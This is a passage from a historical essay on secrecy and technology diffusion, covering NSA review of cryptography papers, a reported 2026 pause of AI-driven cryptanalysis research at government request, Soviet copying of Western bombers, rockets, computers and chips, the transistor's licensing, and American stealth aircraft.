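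By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and the authors had settled both cases with the agency. The review system probably did little harm to research, but it could not have given the NSA much protection. The most important papers had come out before it existed, and any author who disagreed could publish anyway. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would slip through. The system lasted about ten years before the growing use of cryptography overwhelmed it.

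The NSA probably overestimated the danger of public research. One of its mathematicians, Robert Kibler, predicted in 1979 that such research would erode the agency's technical advantage, but Inman later told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments encrypted less of their traffic than the agency had expected. By then, Inman also thought he should have asked how quickly good encryption could reach American companies, whose poor security had helped foreign spies steal designs for the F-35 fighter jet.

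### The dispute of late 2026

The question came up again in 2026, after AI models began finding weaknesses in encryption. On 2 December, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA, and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said jointly that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the operators of classified and military networks to move faster to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*).

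Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had told the government promptly, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027.

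They did not mention a pause in their research. On 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), published on the news site Axios, reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause, partly because officials feared that China might steal the work. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

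Reuters reported more details the same day, in a story Geo News published as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two unnamed sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused such research at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work, let it see important findings first and limit what customers could do with commercial models. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding. If they were, they would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the government's failed attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s.

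OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about codebreaking. Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, disagreed with slowing the work. She supports careful disclosure, so that defenders have time to respond, but argues that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories (Goldwasser 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument in their statement.

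The Cold War cases only partly support her. Academics rediscovered public-key encryption within a few years, but differential cryptanalysis stayed out of print for at least 16 years. The best evidence that the new secrets will be short-lived is that two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether the weaknesses were the same. A pause is also easier to arrange in 2026 than it was in 1977, when the NSA faced academics who could publish whatever they liked. It now needs the cooperation of only a few companies with the most capable models, as long as foreign models remain behind.

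That may not be long. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working on the same problems, the pause would have used up about two thirds of that lead. However, the general gap between models is a rough guide to progress on one problem. A pause also has an advantage over ordinary secrecy, because it leaves no discovery to steal.

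Outsiders have already begun to guess the secret. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the cryptographic engineer Filippo Valsorda studied which methods the NSA wanted people to abandon and inferred that the companies may have found a way to attack widely used elliptic-curve encryption without a quantum computer. He may be wrong, but foreign codebreakers can read the same guidance and will know where to start looking.

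Keeping the details secret still gives defenders some time to change their systems, but it cannot protect messages that someone has already intercepted. A government that recorded encrypted traffic in 2026 can store it until an attack works, as the Americans did with the Soviet cables.

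## What the Soviet Union gained by copying Western machines

A country can keep a codebreaking method secret for decades, but it has to fly its bombers, fire its missiles and sell its computers, and a rival may then get hold of one. From the 1940s to the 1980s, Soviet engineers took apart many Western machines and built their own versions. Most of these copies are easy to date, so it is possible to measure how far each one lagged behind its original. The denial effect depends on how long Soviet engineers would have needed without the original, which is harder to estimate.

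### A bomber, a rocket, an engine and a missile

The United States twice refused to supply the Soviet Union with the B-29, its most advanced bomber. In 1944 three B-29s in repairable condition landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was still neutral in the war against Japan, so it interned the aircraft and kept them. The United States made no concerted effort to recover them because it put good relations with the Soviet Union first, according to Air & Space Magazine's *Made in the USSR*.

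Andrei Tupolev was already designing his own strategic bomber, but it was late and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. In June 1945 Stalin ordered him to copy the B-29 instead. *Carbon Copy Bomber*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how Tupolev's engineers took one B-29 apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order and assigned each part to a suitable factory. They used the second for test flights and kept the third whole as a reference.

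The copy, the Tu-4, entered service in 1949, five years after the B-29. Its shape was easier to copy than its materials and equipment. Kaiserslautern American's *Soviet Bull* lists light alloys, pressurised cabins, remote-controlled guns and electronics as beyond Soviet industry in 1945. Even the sheet metal was a problem, because American mills rolled it in fractions of an inch and Soviet mills in millimetres. Engineers had to choose new thicknesses for many parts without making the aircraft too heavy or too weak.

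Western observers learned of the copy at a Moscow air show in August 1947. According to Wikipedia's *Tupolev Tu-4*, they assumed that the first three bombers were the interned B-29s, until a fourth appeared and revealed that the Soviet Union had built its own. The Soviet Union eventually built 847, but by 1949 the United States was already flying a larger bomber and testing a jet-powered one. Building the Tu-4 had forced Soviet industry to modernise, and that industry produced Tupolev's own jet bomber in the 1950s.

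The R-1 rocket was a copy of the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany fired at London and Antwerp from September 1944. American troops reached the main V-2 factory first and removed parts for about a hundred missiles. Most of the leading designers went to the United States. The Soviet Union got the factory, what the Americans left behind and some of the less senior specialists. Soviet factories could match only about a third of the kinds of steel the Germans had used, so engineers had to find substitutes for the rest. The R-1 entered service in 1950, six years after the V-2, and could still fly only about 270 kilometres.

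Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet missile team, wanted to skip copying the German V-2 and build a missile with twice its range, but the government made him copy it first. The copy, called the R-1, was close to useless as a weapon. Building it may still have been worth the time as training, because the same team launched the first satellite in 1957 on a rocket of its own design.

In 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell the Soviet Union the Nene, Britain's best jet engine, and Soviet engineers copied it without a licence. They put it into the MiG-15, a swept-wing fighter of their own design that entered service in 1949. The US Navy's Panther, which used the same engine under licence, entered service that year too. In Korea the MiG-15 outperformed the Panther and inflicted such heavy losses on B-29s that their daylight raids could not continue. By putting a copied engine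 in its own aircraft, the Soviet Union had caught up with the leading makers of jet fighters. A British refusal to sell the Nene would probably have delayed this, because Soviet engines of the time were much weaker.

The Soviet Union got the Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking missile, by luck. In September 1958 a Taiwanese fighter fired one at a Chinese MiG, and it stuck in the aircraft without exploding. China passed it to Moscow, and Soviet engineers had their copy, the K-13, in service by 1960. They had been designing bulkier, more complicated missiles, and one engineer later compared the Sidewinder to a university course in missile building.

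| Original | How the Soviet Union got it | Copy in service | Lag behind the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 bomber | Emergency landings, 1944 | Tu-4, 1949 | 5 years |
| V-2 rocket | Captured factory and parts, 1945 | R-1, 1950 | 6 years |
| Nene jet engine | Open purchase, 1946 | In the MiG-15, 1949 | None, compared with the Panther |
| Sidewinder missile | Unexploded missile, 1958 | K-13, 1960 | 4 years |

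A lag mattered more when the technology was changing quickly. Five years was long enough for jet bombers to start replacing propeller-driven ones, but air forces kept using missiles of the Sidewinder's basic design for decades.

### The decision to copy IBM

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union had several families of computers that could not run one another's programs. IBM had announced System/360 in 1964, a range of small and large computers that all ran the same software. In 1966 a Moscow institute under Sergei Lebedev, the leading Soviet computer designer, began planning a comparable range, which became known as Ryad (Russian for "row"). By 1967 Soviet leaders had accepted that their earlier attempts to catch up had failed and that the gap was still growing.

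Ryad began as a purely Soviet project, but Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined in 1969. The CIA thought the final decision to follow IBM's pattern came the same year. *Soviet RYAD Computer Program*, a CIA memorandum, explains that Moscow hoped to save time and money.

The saving was mainly in software. A program is written for a particular set of instructions and will run on any computer that executes them, whatever its circuits. Ryad's engineers therefore designed their own circuits to execute IBM's instructions, which let them use a huge library of Western programs. They had no right to it, since, according to Kuzminskiy, Soviet organisations had tried and failed to license IBM's operating system in 1967. Adapting the software was still a large job. A participant recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic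 Computers (Part II)* that the experienced staff could not do all the work and that recruiting many new graduates was decisive.

IBM's design also had technical advantages. It stored each character in eight bits, which allows 256 characters. The BESM-6, Lebedev's best machine, used six bits, which allows only 64, too few for capital and small letters in both the Russian and Latin alphabets. According to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, Soviet researchers also found that System/360 programs needed between a third and two thirds as much memory as similar programs on BESM machines.

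Copying displaced original Soviet work. Lebedev opposed it, and Ryad took engineers and factories that might have developed his designs further. At a NATO conference in 1969, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra called the decision to copy a great American victory, though he also disliked the design of System/360. Original Soviet work did not stop altogether. Factories went on making the BESM-6 into the 1980s, and Lebedev's institute developed a new line of computers for the armed forces.

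The first Ryad computers appeared in 1972, seven years after IBM delivered its first System/360 and two years after IBM announced its next series. The CIA memorandum estimated that the programme was at least three years behind schedule. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), a survey of the project, judged the machines backward by Western and Japanese standards but still of considerable economic importance.

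Following IBM guaranteed some delay, but it didn't make a seven-year delay inevitable. The American company Amdahl also built computers that ran IBM's software, and in 1975 it delivered one that was faster than IBM's own. Amdahl could buy excellent chips and disk drives, and its founder had helped design System/360. Ryad's builders had to use Soviet-bloc components, so they would probably have been well behind with any design.

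### Why a chip does not reveal how to make it

Soviet factories also copied the chips themselves. Most Soviet chips were copies of Western ones, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The best known was a version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor. Soviet engineers called it the KR580IK80A, using Intel's number in the name to avoid confusion.

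An engineer can work out where each transistor on a chip sits and what it connects to by stripping the chip one layer at a time and photographing it under a microscope. This does not show how hot the furnace was, how pure the gases were or how the factory kept dust off the silicon. Measurements of the finished layers give some clues, but many manufacturing processes would produce a similar-looking chip, and most of them would ruin too many chips during production.

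Small differences in the manufacturing process have large effects on how many chips work. Suppose a factory makes a chip in 100 steps, and each step ruins 1 percent of the chips that reach it. About 37 percent (0.99¹⁰⁰) survive. If each step at a second factory using the same layout ruins 3 percent, only about 5 percent survive. The first factory gets more than seven times as many working chips from the same materials.

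In 1987, a panel of the American National Academies examined the intelligence on Soviet copying. According to the Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, copying dense chips was generally unproductive because success depended more on the manufacturing process than on anything visible in the device. The panel noted that even American firms with all the equipment and every detail of the process needed great care and considerable time to reproduce a product in their own foreign factories. It concluded that losing a few units of most products was unlikely to matter much militarily.

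Production machines differed because one precision grinder or chip tester could help produce thousands of other items. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. In a single year in the early 1970s it illegally obtained 99 diffusion furnaces and 30 machines for growing silicon crystals. According to the 1985 report, this equipment cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years.

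Other experts saw less progress. The National Academies panel put the Soviet Union 5 to 10 years behind in most technology with both civilian and military uses and thought it was not closing the gap. Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser later put the lag in computers and microelectronics at 15 years. The estimates may differ partly because some are based on first working copies and others on bulk production.

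Copying was also becoming harder. Intel's 8080 had roughly 5,000 transistors, while its 1985 microprocessor had 275,000. The 1985 report predicted that tracing hundreds of thousands of connections and mastering the processes behind them would take so long that the gap would widen again. The National Academies panel thought that dependence on outdated Western technology might already have widened it.

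### Ordering Western technology by list

The Soviet state collected foreign technology to order. Designers in 12 defence industries submitted requests to the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK), which compiled them into a list with priorities and price limits. It then assigned each item to the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry or another collector. East European intelligence services, including East Germany's, helped. The commission offered up to 170,000 roubles for parts of a cruise missile's computer memory, and 4.5 million for an American machine that tested memory chips. The collectors got the tester, and Soviet engineers copied it.

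A separate programme bought production equipment in bulk, often through front companies. Richard Mueller, a West German dealer who supplied computers and chipmaking equipment, had more than 75 firms at one point.

Factory managers had their own reasons to want foreign machines. Hanson's *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* explains that Soviet suppliers tended to deliver late, neglect quality and offer no repairs. Once planners had approved a foreign purchase, the plan included the money for it. The main limits on these purchases were a shortage of Western currency and CoCom's export controls.

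In 1970, as relations with the West were improving, the KGB set up Directorate T, a unit for scientific espionage. Weiss describes in *Duping the Soviets* how it exploited official visits. On a tour of Boeing, one guest put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leading figures in the Soviet computer industry got visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and chip firm to the tour, which left the Pentagon no time to object.

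Western governments learned the scale of this effort from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated what Directorate T collected. In 1981 he began giving its documents to French intelligence, which called him Farewell. Weiss counts 4,000 documents, while Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, gives about 4,000 pages. The documents included the names of more than 200 officers and lists of what the collectors had obtained and, most usefully, what they still wanted.

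In January 1982 Weiss, who worked on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, suggested to the head of the CIA that the United States supply some of the missing items itself, with hidden faults. By his account, doctored chips got into Soviet military equipment, faulty turbines into a gas pipeline and flawed plans into chemical plants. He calls the operation a great success that the Soviet Union never detected, but he was judging his own idea. It would have done damage even if Soviet officials had found out, because engineers would have had to doubt everything the KGB brought them. Beria had feared in the 1940s that the atomic intelligence was such a trap.

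Western governments also used the names Vetrov supplied to expel or expose about 200 Soviet officers and their sources. The Soviet authorities executed Vetrov in January 1985.

### What the savings figures are worth

The Pentagon published the 1985 report on 18 September without naming the organisation that had prepared it, which was almost certainly the CIA. Robert Gates, the agency's head of analysis, sent copies to sympathetic outsiders that day. In one covering note, *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (Gates, 1985), he wrote that "you may find the graphics and style familiar."

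The figures for these gains come mostly from Soviet sources. Each ministry estimated what Western technology had saved it, and the Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) added up the estimates for the Communist Party leadership. Between 1976 and 1980, Soviet collectors obtained more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents. Military projects used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents. The ministries reported saving 1.4 billion roubles in research costs. Two of them, responsible for aircraft and for armour and optics, claimed about a third of that sum. The CIA calculated that their share was equivalent to more than 100,000 person-years of work.

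Everyone in this chain had some reason to favour large numbers. The collectors wanted credit, and the Pentagon wanted tighter export controls. The report acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, but judged the savings estimates conservative because they left out buildings and equipment. Weiss is less cautious, crediting the KGB's collectors with filling two thirds to three quarters of their orders, while the 1985 report gives about a third a year for the whole system. Some of this difference may arise because Weiss counted over longer periods.

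American estimates could be far larger than Soviet ones. In 1984 *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported a claim that the Soviet Union had saved over $100 billion. By comparison, 1.4 billion roubles was about $2.2 billion at the rate the CIA used for research savings. A separate Pentagon study tried to estimate the Soviet savings and the cost to the West, but the National Academies panel found its methods and conclusions unconvincing. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who led the campaign for tighter controls, denounced the panel's report because the panel included business representatives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. The panel also included people with defence and intelligence backgrounds.

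The savings look modest compared with the collection budget. The VPK reserved about half a billion roubles a year for collecting single items and documents, or some 2.5 billion over five years, while its ministries said they had saved 1.4 billion. This comparison is rough, because the collectors probably did not spend the whole reserve, as most orders went unfilled, and the savings figure covers only some of what they collected. The report's dollar figures cannot be compared directly, because it converted the reserve at $2.80 to the rouble and the savings at $1.60.

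Measuring the benefit in money also leaves out much of it, because Soviet designers might not have managed to develop some of the items alone. The most impressive example was a set of documents on the radar of the American F-18 fighter. Soviet officials estimated that the documents saved their aircraft and radar industries five years of development and 35 million roubles. According to the report, projects already well advanced usually saved up to two years.

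Yet according to the same report, the time the Soviet Union took to bring an advanced weapon into service "remains about the same". Soviet engineers seem to have used Western technology to build more sophisticated weapons rather than to finish them sooner. A copied radar, for example, can make a fighter much more dangerous without bringing forward its first flight. Adding up the years saved on individual projects is therefore a risky way to measure changes in the American lead.

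### Has complexity made copying harder?

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), military technology scholars Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that copying worked better in the past because weapons were simpler. They compare Germany's attempt to match British battleships before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which made earlier battleships obsolete, and Germany had launched a comparable ship by 1908. A century later, China was still struggling to match American fighters, despite computer espionage and a global market in components.

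They think a huge increase in complexity explains the difference. A fighter of the late 1950s had around a thousand lines of software, while the F-35 has several million. As the number of parts grows, the number of ways they can interfere with one another grows faster. Going from 100 parts to 1,000 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 499,500. Engineers discover many of the bad combinations only by building and testing. What they learn is tacit knowledge spread across large organisations, and a thief who downloads the drawings does not get it.

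Fighter engines must also be very reliable. *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) notes that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. China had trouble with engines even in its older fighters.

The Soviet chip industry fits this argument well, but the B-29 fits it less well. *Military Technology* (2019), by the same scholars, counts Stalin's Soviet Union among the countries that imitated successfully when technology was simpler. The B-29, however, was among the most complicated machines of its time, and the programme to build it had cost more than the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union copied it in about four years from Stalin's order by giving the job enormous priority. Complexity increases the resources needed to copy a machine, but some governments are willing to commit them.

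China's later progress also counts against the more confident version of the argument. The Washington research group CNAS (2019) was already warning that China might match American military technology, which the Soviet Union had failed to do. China has since built a large fleet of J-20 stealth fighters, increasingly with Chinese engines, and in 2024 it began flying two newer designs. Some of this progress came from China's own research, so it is not clear evidence that imitation got easier. But a country that starts by copying can develop the skills that Gilli and Gilli say it lacks, as Korolev's team did with the V-2.

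Copying also remains quick when the product is simple. In 2025 the American armed forces deployed a cheap attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed.

Software is a different kind of exception. IBM's operating system for System/360 was among the most complicated products of the 1960s and took thousands of people to write. Soviet programmers could use it without repeating that work or learning how IBM had done it. They needed a copy of the program and a computer that ran the same instructions, and building the computer was the harder part.

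## How secrecy and openness affected a country's own programmes

A country that hides its technology from rivals also hides it from most of its own engineers. In 1970 the Defense Science Board's task force named three American fields that it thought had done better in the open: electronics after the release of wartime research in 1946, transistors, and civilian nuclear reactors. It gave each example one sentence and no evidence. The government was also helping all three fields in other ways, often by buying their products, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from openness.

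### Radar and computers after 1946

The task force claimed that releasing the wartime results had greatly increased the American lead in computers and in microwave electronics, the basis of radar. But the published radar research also helped the Soviet Union, so the American lead grew only if American engineers made better use of it than Soviet engineers. The Americans probably did, since they had more money and better factories, but the task force gave no measurements to show this.

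In computing, some of the first benefits of American openness went to Britain. The US Army had paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania, and showed it to the press in February 1946. That summer the university held a course on how to design a better computer. Maurice Wilkes came from Cambridge for the end of the course and had a computer of the new kind working in 1949, about two years before Pennsylvania did.

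Britain had also built electronic machines, called Colossus, to break German ciphers during the war. It then dismantled most of them and kept them secret until the 1970s, so engineers who had not been codebreakers learned nothing from them. The secrecy may still have harmed British computing less than one would expect, because people who had worked with Colossus took their experience elsewhere. Max Newman, who had run the section that used it, founded a computer laboratory in Manchester, where in June 1948 a small machine became the first to run a program stored in its own electronic memory.

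### How the transistor got out

Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, built the first working transistor in December 1947. Its head, Mervin Kelly, at first imitated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project. According to *True Genius* (Hoddeson, 2002), he declared the invention "Bell Labs confidential" and gave it the code name "Surface States Project".

Kelly also feared that the armed forces would classify the transistor. On 23 June 1948, a week before the public announcement, his colleague Ralph Bown demonstrated it to a group of officers. Bown told them the press would soon see the same demonstration but deliberately did not ask for permission (PBS, *Telling the Military*, 1999). Some officers wanted to keep the transistor secret, but nobody told Bell to stop. Slomovic (1988) notes in *Anteing Up* that Bell could do this only because it had paid for the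 research itself.

The question arose again during the Korean War, when the armed forces wanted secrecy and the Justice Department was suing AT&T for monopolising its market. Bell's first transistor symposium, in September 1951, was a compromise. It admitted only American citizens and people the armed services had cleared, according to EEJournal. One engineer who attended recalled, in SMECC's *Attending the 1951 Symposium*, that Bell shared its manufacturing secrets only with companies that bought licences.

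In April 1952 Bell taught other companies how to make transistors. More than 100 people from about 40 firms came for nine days and toured the factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. A licence cost $25,000, which counted towards later royalties. Engineers relied so heavily on the published proceedings that they called them "Ma Bell's Cookbook".

To measure what followed the 1952 symposium, Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, counted how often other companies' patents cited 72 patents from Bell's transistor group. They compared these with other firms' patents that had the same publication year, technical field and number of earlier citations. After the symposium, ten transistor patents together gained about two extra citations a year. Ten comparison patents together received about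 one and a half a year, so the increase was around 135 percent. Young and small companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase.

Bell's two main transistor patents were already public by 1951, so releasing the basic information cannot explain the jump in citations that began in 1952. That year, Bell let other companies use the invention and showed them how to make it. Companies that attended the symposia responded most strongly relative to their size, but most of the extra citations came from inventors who had not attended. Nagler and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of the training from that of the licences. They also could not tell whether the licensing produced new inventions or only made them happen sooner.

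Bell was generous partly because its engineer Jack Morton expected the company to learn from other firms' improvements, and partly because its managers hoped to look less like monopolists in court. When AT&T settled the antitrust case in 1956, it had to license all its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that this produced a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. AT&T still dominated the telephone business, so a firm that developed better telephone equipment had almost nobody to sell it to.

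Licensing also helped foreign companies. Sony, then a struggling young firm, took a licence in 1953 and by 1957 had brought out a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. By the 1980s, Japanese chipmakers were taking markets from American firms. Openness had strengthened commercial rivals, though in a country allied with the United States.

### Who bought the chips

The other main explanation for the success of American electronics is military spending. According to Slomovic, the government bought 38 percent of the semiconductors that American firms shipped in 1955 and 48 percent in 1960, and paid roughly twice as much per device as private customers. It also bought every integrated circuit (a chip that combines many components) in 1962 and about 85 percent of them in 1964. NASA wanted them for the computer that would guide Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force for its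 Minuteman II missile.

These orders did not produce the inventions. A 1977 study that Slomovic quotes concluded that "substantially none" of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from military-sponsored projects. Jack Kilby built the first integrated circuit at Texas Instruments in 1958 without government funding, although the company had military customers in mind. Bell's openness had helped to train inventors such as Kilby, who learned about transistors on its course. The government provided the first large market for their work.

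The military also made its suppliers share technical knowledge. It usually wanted at least two firms to be able to make each part, so the firm that had designed a chip had to teach a competitor how to produce it. Slomovic credits this policy with spreading know-how through the industry. Much of the skill behind the secret missiles' electronics passed between companies that also sold to civilians.

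A later Pentagon programme, VHSIC, was less open. It began in 1979 to fund very fast chips for weapons, and eventually cost almost $1 billion. The Pentagon restricted both the chips and the methods of making them so that the Soviet Union could not copy them. Intel and Advanced Micro Devices refused to take part, citing possible security restrictions. The firms that joined put in about $300 million of their own money and complained that they could not freely sell the results while Japanese competitors advanced.

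By 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was getting the new chips. The contractors blamed cautious weapons managers and high prices, but the restrictions probably helped raise those prices by keeping production runs small. Intel had developed a chip with over a million transistors without the programme and was about to release it.

Intel could refuse because the government's share of the semiconductor market had fallen to 12 percent by 1977. A firm making integrated circuits in 1962 had no customers except the government and would have had to accept almost any security rule. Restrictions therefore hurt the government more in the 1980s, when it needed firms that no longer depended on its orders.

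### Civilian reactors

The task force wrote that reactor research "accelerated remarkably" after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s. But besides releasing information, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors for the first time, and the government then helped pay for demonstration plants. In 1957 Congress also limited companies' liability for accidents.

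A state could develop a power reactor in secret. The leading American design, the pressurised-water reactor, came out of Admiral Hyman Rickover's secret work on submarines. Rickover also directed the construction of the first large American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 and used the same type of reactor. The Soviet Union had connected a small reactor to its electricity grid in 1954, before the declassification in the United States.

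The United States wanted a private nuclear industry, which required declassifying reactor designs because an electricity company could hardly buy a reactor whose design it was not allowed to see. Even after declassification, companies began ordering reactors in large numbers only in the mid-1960s.

### Two Moon programmes

The Moon race seems to be a clear contest between an open programme and a secret one. The law that created NASA in 1958 required it to publicise its work as widely as practicable, and in May 1961 President Kennedy publicly promised a landing by the end of the decade. The Soviet government hid even the name of its chief rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, until he died in 1966. His Moon rocket, the N1, flew four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed each time while its first stage was firing. The government suspended the programme in 1974 and did not admit until 1989 that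 it had tried to land people on the Moon.

But Soviet space work was just as secret in 1957 and 1961, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and the first person into space. Secrecy alone therefore cannot explain why it later fell behind. It probably did so mainly because its leaders approved a Moon landing only in August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's promise, and then underfunded the project.

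They also divided that money between rivals. Vladimir Chelomei had a separate project to send cosmonauts around the Moon without landing. Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet designer of rocket engines, disagreed with Korolev about fuel and would not build the engines he wanted. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, who made aircraft engines and had little experience with rockets. Kuznetsov's engines were fairly small, so the N1 needed 30 of them in its first stage, while the first stage of the American Saturn V had five engines.

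Thorough testing mattered more for a rocket with many engines. If each engine works 99 percent of the time, all the engines work on about 95 percent of flights for a rocket with five (0.99⁵), but on only about 74 percent for a rocket with 30 (0.99³⁰). The N1 could in principle keep flying after losing a few engines, but the system that shut down faulty engines contributed to its first two failures.

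NASA fired complete Saturn V first stages on the ground before flying them. To save time and money, the Soviet programme never built a stand for testing the N1's complete first stage. The N1's early engines could be fired only once, so engineers tested a sample from each batch and flew the others. Korolev's deputy for testing, Leonid Voskresensky, wanted a stand and lost the argument.

Outside critics might have helped Voskresensky. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts on the launch pad in January 1967, NASA had to answer to Congress and published a long report on what had gone wrong. It spent 21 months redesigning and testing the spacecraft before flying another crew. Soviet engineers did not have to account for their mistakes in public. But public scrutiny did not always make NASA cautious. It flew all three stages on the Saturn V's first flight, although some of its own engineers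 had wanted to add them one at a time.

Kennedy's public deadline may have mattered more than outside criticism, because it made the Moon programme embarrassing to abandon. Soviet leaders could start their secret programme late, underfund it and stop it without explaining themselves.

American spy satellites photographed the N1's launch site, so secrecy did not hide the rocket from American intelligence. It hid the engines better. Kuznetsov kept dozens of an improved model in storage after the programme ended, and an American company bought some in the 1990s. They were more efficient than any American engine that burned the same fuel. In 2013 they powered a rocket that launched an American cargo ship to the International Space Station.

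### The Soviet theory behind stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft reflect very little radar energy back to the radar. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft depends on the fourth root of its radar cross-section σ, a measure of how strongly it reflects:

detection distance ∝ σ^(1/4).

In 1974 the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set out to cut this distance to a tenth, which required making the cross-section 10,000 times smaller. Westwick notes in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021) that shrinking an ordinary aircraft that much would leave something the size of a gnat. The designers needed to keep the aircraft large and change its shape, so they had to predict the echo from each shape they considered.

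Part of the answer came from Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at the Soviet Defence Ministry's main radar institute. A radar wave makes electric currents flow across a metal surface, and these currents produce the echo. The usual method of calculating it, called physical optics, treated each small patch of the surface as part of an endless flat sheet. Ufimtsev (1962), in *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, wrote the actual current as

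*j* = *j*⁰ + *j*¹,

where *j*⁰ is the current on the flat sheet and *j*¹ is the extra current that curves and edges cause. On a large object with sharp edges, the extra current is strong only within about a wavelength of them. Ufimtsev worked out its contribution by treating each edge as part of an endless wedge, for which mathematicians already had an exact solution.

In many directions, the extra current near edges changes the echo only slightly. But a stealth aircraft's flat panels are tilted to reflect radar waves away from the radar, so its edges can produce much of the echo. The foreword to Ufimtsev's book said that the extra currents sometimes made the main contribution, and that some of the results were of interest for radar.

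The Soviet Union published Ufimtsev's book openly in 1962. The US Air Force translated it in 1971 and cleared the translation for unlimited public release. Ben Rich, who ran Skunk Works, the Lockheed division that developed the F-117 stealth aircraft, later called Ufimtsev's work the "Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology". Westwick thinks it mattered especially at Northrop, which built the B-2 stealth bomber. Either way, Soviet openness helped American designers build aircraft to evade Soviet radar.

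Keeping Ufimtsev's book secret would probably have slowed the Americans, but not stopped them. The US Air Force had been paying for research on radar echoes since the 1950s, particularly at universities in Michigan and Ohio, and Ufimtsev had followed the unclassified American work. American designers also had powerful computers for the calculations and flight controls that could keep an unstable aircraft in the air.

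The Soviet Union had Ufimtsev's theory for at least nine years before the US Air Force translated it, but did not build a comparable stealth aircraft. It probably lost more by failing to use his work than by publishing it.

### How the United States kept stealth secret

The American stealth programme began in 1974 at the lowest level of classification. In 1976, as serious development began, the Pentagon moved it to the highest. The government admitted in 1980 that the programme existed, but even Britain did not hear about the F-117 until late 1985. The government did not reveal the aircraft publicly until November 1988, five years after it had entered service.

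By 1975, Soviet officials had learned of the programme from American trade magazines, but they could not rely on what they read about performance. Published estimates of the B-2's radar cross-section ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre, and the CIA partly welcomed the confusion.

The details of the F-117 stayed secret for much longer, although Soviet spies were trying to infiltrate the companies that built stealth aircraft. For the first five years it was in service, Soviet air defence designers had to prepare for an aircraft whose shape and abilities they did not reliably know. In January 1991 F-117s attacked Baghdad through a dense network of radar defences, and none were shot down during the war. The aircraft had been public for two years by then, so its success did not depend on keeping its existence secret.

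It is unclear how much this secrecy would have delayed a Soviet version, because the panels and radar-absorbing materials were very hard to make. Kelly Johnson, who founded Skunk Works, claimed that the Soviet Union could not have copied an earlier Lockheed aircraft, the SR-71, even from the blueprints, because it could not cut, shape and weld titanium. He was probably exaggerating, since Soviet shipyards built submarines with titanium hulls. But stealth aircraft are also hard to build even with the design, and other countries have struggled to reproduce them.

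Secrecy raised costs and hindered work in a country's own programmes. Westwick estimates that security added perhaps 15 percent to the cost of the B-2, not counting the time workers lost because they could not share information. New employees were paid for weeks or months while they waited for clearances. Westwick credits both companies' success partly to close contact between designers and production workers, but classification separated the B-2's designers from the people building it.

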